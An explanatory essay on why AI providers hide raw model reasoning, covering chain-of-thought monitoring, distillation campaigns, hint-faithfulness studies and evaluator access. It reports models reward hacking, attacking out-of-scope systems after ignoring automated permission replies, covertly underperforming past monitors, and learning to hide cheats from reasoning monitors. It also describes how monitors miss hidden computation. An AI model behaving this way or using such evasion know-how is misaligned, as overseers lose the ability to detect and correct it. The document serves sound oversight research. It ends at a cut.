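OpenAI wrote that readable and faithful reasoning would let it "read the mind" of a model, for example to check whether the model was manipulating a user. For this to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users. Reasoning without that training might be objectionable, so OpenAI would not show it.

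The newsletter Asimov's Addendum, in *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, describes a related fear, that showing the reasoning would give OpenAI an incentive to clean it up. The full argument has five steps:

1. If training rewards only the answer, the model has little reason to make its reasoning look acceptable, so a plan to deceive someone may appear in writing.
2. If users can read the reasoning, some passages will offend or alarm them, and the provider will come under pressure to make the text presentable.
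3. The provider responds by training the model to write more acceptable reasoning.
4. The model learns to leave out the objectionable words but keeps some of the behaviour.
5. A monitor reading the text now misses cases it would have caught before.

A model might deceive its user in 100 of 10,000 tasks and reveal this in its reasoning 80 times. After training on the reasoning, it might deceive users 60 times and reveal it 12 times. Deception would be rarer, but undetected deception would have risen from 20 cases to 48. A provider that counted only the cases revealed in the reasoning would see a fall from 80 to 12 and think the training had worked very well.

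OpenAI has since made such monitoring one of its layers of defence, according to its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Damage to the reasoning text would therefore weaken a safeguard the company already uses.

Still, the argument mainly supports keeping reactions to the reasoning out of training, which a provider could do while publishing the text. Hiding the text removes much of the temptation to train on complaints about it, but also makes it harder to verify that the provider isn't doing so. If the reasoning were public, outsiders might notice that it had become more polite from one version to the next, a possible sign of such training. Sharing the text with vetted researchers would also add little of the pressure described in step 2, because they want to find objectionable passages.

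Showing users a summary only partly relieves the pressure on a provider to change the model's reasoning. If users complain about something in a summary, the provider can change the summarizer and leave the reasoning alone. But an accurate summary of an alarming passage will alarm users too, so to relieve the pressure completely, the summarizer would have to leave out some of the passages that matter most to an overseer.

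In the announcement that gave its rule against training the reasoning, OpenAI also said it had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them. On difficult harmful prompts, 93% of o1-preview's responses were safe, compared with 71% of GPT-4o's. Teaching a model to consult a safety rule in its reasoning is different from penalizing it for thoughts that break the rule, but both can make the reasoning look more compliant.

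### Unfiltered text and private information

The case for shielding users is strongest for consumer products. A model might work through dangerous instructions in its reasoning before deciding to refuse, and a reader of the raw text would get the instructions anyway.

Providers can keep harmful reasoning from users without hiding all of it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic encrypted only the rare passages it judged potentially harmful. A filter will miss some passages, and those misses matter more as models learn more about weapons or hacking. But a developer debugging software could accept unpleasant language that a provider would not want to show a child using a chatbot.

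Anthropic later gave privacy as a reason for tying thinking blocks to the account that created them. Matthew Green, writing on Cryptography Engineering, also suspected that the blocks could contain sensitive data the model would not otherwise share.

These are good reasons to hide the reasoning from strangers, and often from an application's end users, who might otherwise read the developer's confidential instructions in it. They apply less strongly to the developer, who supplied those instructions and already has the conversation. Green found no sign that the provider adds a secret system prompt when developers call GPT or Claude directly, so the reasoning may contain few provider secrets to protect.

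### Distillation campaigns

Willison interpreted OpenAI's mention of "competitive advantage" in 2024 as a wish to stop other companies from training models on its reasoning. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, is an ordinary technique that providers use to make smaller versions of their own models. They object to competitors doing it without permission.

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. It said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters (*OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, carried in The News).

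The same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The range of questions suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attempts in general to researchers and companies around the world.

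Anthropic has published the most numbers. The table combines figures from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) and the September 2026 edition of its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. An exchange is a request and the model's response.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
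| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | – | No total given; bought transcripts from resellers |

Between the two reports, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

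The totals don't show how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic does not say how many. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence", based partly on account and network data that outsiders can't examine.

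In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1, and Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Part of the discrepancy may be because the advisory is counting later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are reasons to be careful with the details.

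### What hidden reasoning is worth to a copier

The distillation campaigns against Anthropic took place after it had stopped showing raw reasoning, so hiding the reasoning did not prevent them. Much of what the companies behind them wanted was visible anyway. MiniMax, for example, targeted coding and tool use, and developers have to receive the code and the tool requests for their products to work.

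Several companies nevertheless went to considerable trouble to get the reasoning. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Alibaba presumably expected to gain something from the reasoning that the answers lacked.

Muennighoff and colleagues' s1 model, which learned from only 1,000 questions with Gemini's reasoning, suggests that even a small amount of reasoning can be useful for training. In the campaigns Anthropic reported in February, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so two accounts could have collected 1,000 examples. This strengthens the case for hiding the reasoning, because a provider that looks for unusually heavy use would probably not notice 1,000 requests. But s1 learned from answers as well as reasoning, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

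A model trained only on a stronger model's answers may learn less than it seems to. Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that models trained to imitate a stronger one pick up its style but not its underlying ability, according to notes by ziyunli. That warning predates reasoning models, and the models trained in later imitation campaigns were much stronger to begin with.

Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation can significantly improve coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says that summarizing makes stolen transcripts less useful. It gives no figures for either claim, and the first doesn't distinguish between distilling from a model's reasoning and distilling from its answers.

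A direct way to test how much withholding raw reasoning hinders copying would be to train three identical student models on the same questions. The first would get only the answers, the second the answers with summaries, and the third the answers with raw reasoning. If they scored 50%, 58% and 60% on new questions, providing summaries instead of raw reasoning would lower the student's score by only 2 points. If they scored 50%, 52% and 70%, it would lower the score by 18 points. Providers have the raw reasoning and the summarizers, so they could run this test and publish the scores without releasing any of the text.

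### Copies without safeguards

Google describes distillation mainly as theft of intellectual property. Its Threat Intelligence Group says distillation does not typically put average users at risk, and that the risk falls mostly on companies that build or offer models. However, the group mentions that someone might copy a coding model to use it without guardrails.

Anthropic puts far more weight on misuse. In February, it argued that a copied model is unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that releasing the copy openly would spread these dangerous abilities further. In September, it added that a model trained on copied exchanges can gain such abilities even if the exchanges contain little about biology or hacking, because general reasoning carries over to those subjects.

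If that is right, blocking requests about dangerous topics is not enough, and a provider also has a safety reason to hide its models' reasoning on mathematics and ordinary programming. How strong that reason is depends on how much hiding the reasoning slows down someone trying to copy the model, and there is no public figure for that.

How much safeguards against copying achieve also depends on what the copier does next. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable after the model's safeguards got in the way, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. In December 2026, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* described a similar shift by many Chinese developers away from Anthropic and OpenAI. Driving a copier to a rival protects a company's commercial lead but does much less to prevent misuse,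 because the copier may get similar abilities from the rival. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop such copying at all.

### What developers and researchers lose

When a provider hides the reasoning, a developer loses the quickest way to find out why a model went wrong. If an expenses app rejects a valid hotel receipt, the raw reasoning might show that the model read 04/05 as 5 April when the hotel meant 4 May, and one line about date formats would fix it. Without the reasoning, the developer has to change the date, the currency and the layout in turn until the result changes. Willison objected to o1 for this reason, writing that for a developer "interpretability and transparency are everything". When o1-preview came out, developers did not even get the summaries that ChatGPT users saw.

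Providers can fairly reply that the reasoning might give the date as the cause of the rejection when the real cause was something else. The developer would still need to test the explanation, but would know what to test first. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages and said it trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer. If open-weight models are a guide, this is only a partial remedy, because their answers often left out a misleading hint that was acknowledged in their reasoning.

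Researchers can't check a provider's claims about reasoning they can't read, including the claim that the provider keeps certain pressures out of training. Access under agreed terms, such as METR has had, partly addresses this objection. But the provider then chooses who studies its model, and other scientists can't repeat the work.

Defences against distillation can also distort research that uses only the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Google says it has defences that can make a student model worse, and Anthropic said in February that it was developing measures to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying. Anthropic identifies distillation by large numbers of repetitive prompts about a narrow set of skills, and a researcher running a benchmark may send similar prompts. If a provider mistook the benchmark for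 distillation and altered the answers, the published score would be based on answers that ordinary customers don't get.

Anthropic says its measures should not make Claude worse for legitimate customers. But customers can't easily detect a subtle change, which was also the complaint about Anthropic's invisible safeguards on Fable 5. Some of the burden already falls on honest users, because Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups after copiers often posed as them. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against easy access to their products.

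### Safety and business motives

Some developers rejected the safety explanation. Two days after o1-preview's release, Solmaz (2024) wrote that OpenAI had hidden the reasoning for "only business reasons", and noted that the company threatened to cut off users who tried to make the model reveal it. But OpenAI had openly listed competitive advantage among its reasons, and a commercial motive does not make the monitoring argument wrong.

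The commercial stakes are large. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked how well Anthropic could defend its lead over Chinese competitors as it prepared to go public. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, as Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai pointed out in a memo. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's complaint about copying alongside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

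A company that cared only about safety and one that cared only about profit might both hide the same text. Outsiders can learn more from cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions:

- **Response to competition.** OpenAI's more detailed summaries after R1's release suggest that commercial pressure affects how much it shows. But OpenAI still withheld the raw text, as the monitoring argument would recommend.
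- **Private access.** Anthropic's 2025 offer to let customers ask its sales team for raw reasoning fits a concern about who receives the text better than a belief that no user should read it.
- **Open releases.** OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B has readable reasoning. OpenAI therefore accepts exposure in some cases, at least for a model it is giving away.
- **Older models.** The reasoning of a model that competitors have overtaken has little left to protect commercially. If a provider published samples of it after removing private and dangerous material, this would suggest that the commercial reason had been the main obstacle.

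None of these cases is decisive, but together they suggest that business considerations affect who sees the reasoning and in how much detail. Providers may still believe the monitoring argument, which would apply even to a provider with no competitors.

### Evidence from open-weight models

R1 and other open-weight models show that a company can offer a useful reasoning model without hiding its reasoning. They are weaker evidence about what a closed provider would lose by showing the reasoning, because a company that gives away its model's parameters has already accepted that others will copy the model.

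R1 also gives mild support to the fear that readers' needs will affect training. DeepSeek rewarded the model for reasoning in one language, which changed how it wrote its reasoning in order to make the text easier to read. Nothing suggests that this reward hid bad behaviour.

The study of misleading hints is more encouraging. Readable reasoning in the 12 open-weight models still revealed many influences that the answers left out, so making reasoning public does not by itself make it uninformative. But following a hint is not very embarrassing, and a provider would feel more pressure to remove passages about deceiving a customer. A fair test would compare two versions of one model, letting users read and complain about the reasoning of only one during development.

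## What raw reasoning tells an overseer, and who may read it

When a model does badly on a test, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, gives this as an example of a question that the model's reasoning could help answer. Most developers never face this question, but overseers do. Overseers are the provider's safety staff and the outside evaluators who judge whether a model is safe to run.

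### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

Some models have openly described their misbehaviour in their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, describes models that exploited flaws in their training rewards, known as reward hacking, and wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Other models wrote that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. Citing work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, the paper argues that a monitor reading such text could catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions.

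A model's reasoning also helps overseers investigate an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, described the models' reasoning as one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

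The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra show in more detail what reasoning can add. The institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a subset of runs chosen because violations were more likely, Astra always considered in its reasoning what was in scope, so the violations were not simple oversights. Sometimes Astra asked for permission, got only an automated message, recognised in its reasoning that the message was automated, and went ahead anyway.

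But the reasoning also made the result harder to interpret. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes because it spotted a real inaccuracy. If the model attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet. An evaluator who saw only the 60 attacks would have missed this problem.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

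OpenAI tests its models with a set of evaluations that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model does a task, and then a monitor, which is another model, answers a question about what it did. The questions are of these types:

- **Intervention.** Researchers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint. Did the change influence the answer?
- **Process.** A mathematics problem can be solved only with certain theorems. Which steps did the model take?
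- **Outcome.** The result has a property that researchers can check, such as code that cheats on its tests. Does it have that property?

The score, called g-mean², combines the monitor's true positive rate (the share of real cases it catches) with its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it clears). It is the square of their geometric mean, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

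A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every bad case but scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI runs each test with a monitor that reads only the reasoning, one that sees only the actions and outputs, and one that sees everything. The two monitors that see the reasoning do substantially better than the one that doesn't, and they generally improve as the reasoning gets longer.

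Astra's reasoning is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the decrease substantial and attributes most of it to length. At medium effort, Astra writes much less than Sol, and more often writes almost nothing. When the two models' reasoning is equally long, most of the difference disappears. So a developer who lowers the effort setting to save money probably also gives the provider's monitor less reasoning to examine.

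In a few tests, Astra's longer reasoning was less informative too. When researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question, it shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning appeared to justify them independently of that opinion.

A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. The improvement was partly real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint. But in one sabotage test, the monitor did better only because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. When the monitor could see everything, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

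OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model misbehaves less. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 of Sol's. The number of flags could also have fallen because the monitor missed more. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor must have caught Astra's misbehaviour less than half as often as Sol's (34/73 is about 0.47). That seems unlikely for acts like deleting data, which are visible in the model's actions, but more plausible for subtle deception.

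### When training affects the reasoning

Providers say they do not use judgements of a model's reasoning to train it, because a model rewarded for clean reasoning might learn to hide its misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues also describe this danger, citing work by Baker and colleagues. More recently, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reproduced the problem in an experiment and tried to fix it (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026).

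The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on programming tasks, rewarding it for passing visible tests and for reasoning that a monitor did not flag. The trained model often wrote code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 1.4% of these cheats.

To repair the model, the team trained it further with a reward for reasoning that is informative about the output. The model answers the same prompt several times. For each output, the reward is:

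reward = (1/L) × [log p(own) − log p(average)]

Here L is the output's length in tokens, p(own) is the output's probability given the reasoning that led to it, and p(average) is the average of its probabilities given the reasoning from each attempt. Suppose there are four attempts, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 given its own reasoning and 0.1 given the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the output were equally likely given the reasoning from any of the attempts, the reward would be 0.

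A model could increase this reward by giving ordinary words private meanings. To discourage this, the team also penalized the model for changing which outputs it produced from a given piece of reasoning. The monitor was not used in the new training, so the model could not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

| Model | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained under pressure from the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
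| Repaired, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Rewarded only for longer reasoning | 3.9% | – |

Longer reasoning alone barely helped. The full method made the reasoning far more useful, but the monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the cheats, so it is better to avoid the damage in the first place.

Training a model to reason briefly does less damage. Anwar and colleagues shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B and scored it on a 0 to 4 scale adapted from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The scale combines *legibility*, whether a person can follow the text, with *coverage*, whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. On difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of that loss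 while keeping 80% of the token savings.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that several frontier models scored high on these measures. They caution that their method measures how readable reasoning is by default and does not replace tests with a model that is trying to evade a monitor.

Outsiders depend on providers to disclose whether training has put such pressure on a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade Astra's reasoning directly, but the reasoning still became less informative. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a section on reasoning that was exposed to grading during training. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, sums up that section as "Quite a Lot".

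### The hint test

Reasoning can leave out important causes even if nobody has trained the model to hide them. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in 2025 with hints, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). These percentages are called faithfulness rates. Chen and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, and the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* later used the same hint method to compare reasoning with answers.

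Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint. The models' faithfulness rates, meaning how often their reasoning acknowledged a hint they had followed, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Across models, the rate was 53.9% for answers suggested by a user and 35.5% for the least acknowledged kind of hint.

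These percentages depend partly on the grading method. In related work, Young applied three grading methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A model that scores 60% in one study is therefore not necessarily more faithful than one that scores 50% in another.

The kind of hint matters even more for safety. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern held generally, tests with harmless hints would understate how useful reasoning is to an overseer. But the finding comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, and Chen and colleagues' result on reward hacking suggests the opposite.

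### Computation that leaves no text

Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. It has become important to measure how much more a model can do this way. The UK AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems and required an immediate answer. It then estimated how long a person would need for problems that each model solved half the time. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, though the institute notes that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data.

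Before Astra's release, a change in its design drew attention to this kind of computation. In a *looped* transformer, each token passes through one block of layers several times, instead of once, before the model produces the next token. The intermediate results are vectors that nobody can read as text, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese".

The Information reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses this method. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use so that the reasoning would stay legible, according to Kahn. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, in a post quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

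Astra is therefore a leading deployed model that does some of its computation in loops but still writes out its reasoning. Raschka, who analysed the reports, points out that looping does not by itself suppress visible reasoning. A model that computes more before each token may need fewer reasoning tokens, but building a larger model would have the same effect. Monitoring a 32-layer model that loops twice should be no harder than monitoring an ordinary 64-layer one.

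Even a factor of two could make a large difference. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the length of the problems a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. On that estimate, twice the layers would multiply the length by about six, because doubling the layers is equivalent to about 2.6 successive 1.3-fold increases, each of which doubles the length. The estimate is rough, and repeating a layer probably adds less than a new layer would. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, quoted in the same post, reports that experts on circuit complexity think a limit on depth helps only if it is very low.

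Critics worried more about future models. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that a provider could train a model with a few loops and later increase the number. Competitors might also go further than OpenAI, since studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. It is unclear how far the method can go. One small research model has run with 64 loops, but the largest looped model described in the literature uses two.

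How much hidden reasoning a looped model can do depends on the details of its design as well as the number of loops. In some designs, early passes on a new token can use stored vectors from late passes on previous tokens. Unlike an ordinary transformer, such a model could carry a long calculation forward without writing it down, even with few loops per token. No public information shows whether Astra works this way.

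Astra has more control over its own reasoning than Sol. When the UK AI Security Institute told models to follow a constraint in their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%, though both had much less control over long stretches of reasoning. The change is worrying because a model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. OpenAI is quite confident that the new design did not cause the change. It found that the change was correlated with Astra's greater ability to work without writing, and is still looking for the cause.

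### What a model still has to write down

The hint test and the monitoring results mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's *propensity* to write down its reasoning and the *necessity* of doing so. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, so the hint test measures propensity. A model that plans a long cyberattack has to write down some intermediate results, because of the limit Li and colleagues proved for long calculations.

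A model's written reasoning can omit many influences on its answer and still expose a complicated plan. OpenAI's tests of Astra support this. When researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded on tasks that need little written reasoning, but on tasks that required long reasoning, it could not hide that reasoning from a monitor with access to everything.

The boundary between these tasks is moving, however, as models become able to do more without writing their reasoning down. The institute's figures are for mathematics, and nobody has shown that they apply to sabotage. If they did, Sol would usually have had to write down its plan for an act of sabotage that took about ten minutes of thought, while Astra could often have planned it without writing anything down.

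Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses that apply even to long reasoning. A model has to write down some of its reasoning, but it could leave out the incriminating part if that part is short enough. Words could drift from their ordinary meanings, although training on human text gives models a strong habit of using normal language. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of earlier models and contains more unclear phrases, but that people can still generally follow it. Some dangerous acts also take little planning, especially if people give a model control over important systems.

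A model needs very little planning to fail a test deliberately, because it only has to give a wrong answer. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform covertly, the company's monitors mostly failed to detect it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Whether a model is underperforming on purpose had seemed to be the question its reasoning was best suited to answer.

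Reasoning that reveals a plan to deceive someone is strong evidence of a problem, but clean reasoning is evidence of safety only to the extent that misbehaviour would have shown up in it. Suppose 1% of a model's runs involve sabotage, and a monitor that reads the reasoning raises no false alarms. If the sabotage requires long reasoning and the monitor catches 90% of it, a run that passes has about a 0.1% chance of containing sabotage. If the sabotage requires little reasoning and the monitor catches only 10%, the chance is still about 0.9%.

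### The provider's own monitors

Software reads most of the raw reasoning. OpenAI runs monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions in all work that involves tools, both inside the company and for customers. An OpenAI monitor may therefore read reasoning about a developer's customers that the developer is not allowed to see. For internal work, the system can page staff who can stop the task.

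There are too many transcripts for people to read them all, so some of the review has to be automated. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious.

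Anthropic found the fourth of those incidents partly because it was preparing material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Its first search, in July, had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and staff came across them in August during that preparation. A provider that reads its own records can overlook a whole category of them, and preparing those records for someone else can reveal the gap.

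OpenAI says it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It has not specified the limit. It is also studying alternatives, including monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead of its text.

### What outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators have seen raw reasoning from several leading models, but the terms vary a great deal. The table compares five evaluations from 2026.

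| Evaluation | What the evaluator saw | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Raw reasoning from the companies' most capable internal models, plus non-public information | METR, but companies could redact their own information or withdraw without explanation |
| Apollo Research's test of Astra | Three days of testing, two of them with visible reasoning | Results appear in OpenAI's system card |
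| UK AI Security Institute's test of Astra | Raw reasoning, for a limited time | Results appear in OpenAI's system card |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive non-public data | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |

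METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing before it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment. It also acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies it evaluates.

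Short or partial access also limits what evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the xhigh effort setting. Apollo had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared this figure with the 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Because Astra's reasoning mentioned testing so often and Apollo had so little time, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence either way.

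The UK AI Security Institute ran out of time to test how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. It also found that up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had planned to use those summaries for some of its monitoring, so the missing summaries are a problem for government evaluators as well as developers.

The access a developer gives an outside reviewer can change within months. In March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For the October review, METR had only the internal version of Anthropic's August report.

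That version still gave METR enough information to disagree with parts of Anthropic's argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

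On 15 October, Anthropic announced much broader access for six METR staff, who would be able to use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessment team. They would also get company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis.

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

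Readers cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI companies move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of evidence that other experts might interpret differently. The new terms at least let METR disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, which is better than the silent withdrawals the pilot allowed.

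### What providers have agreed to disclose

Korbak and colleagues recommend that providers develop standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. OpenAI did all of this to some extent with Astra. It published an unfavourable result, explained why it was releasing the model anyway, and included findings from outside evaluators. However, the recommendations set no minimum score and leave the decision to the provider.

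The position paper makes no recommendation on whether providers should show raw reasoning to the public. Showing it would let users spot and report problems, but the paper raises the concern that providers would come under pressure to make the text look safe.

Companies voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits providers of the most advanced models to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of those models, including the chain of thought where there is one. Models that are as safe as ones already assessed are exempt. The access is for evaluators who study serious risks, so a developer can't use it to find out why an app rejected a receipt.

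There is no common standard for how readable a model's reasoning must be. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry if the reports about Astra were true. But the companies had never agreed on how much unwritten computation would cross that line. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard and told him it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Such a standard could set a maximum for what a model can do without writing, using a measure like the UK institute's, and a minimum for how much misbehaviour a monitor must catch.

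## Measuring hidden reasoning from outside

Developers who cannot read a model's reasoning can still observe the number of reasoning tokens the provider reports, the time a response takes, the size of the encrypted reasoning block and what the model does next. These tend to change with the amount of reasoning, so a secret can also leak through the length of the reasoning. Developers use these signals to check whether they were billed correctly and whether a model has started to think less. In early 2026, there was a public dispute over whether Claude had started to think less in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

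### What a bill shows

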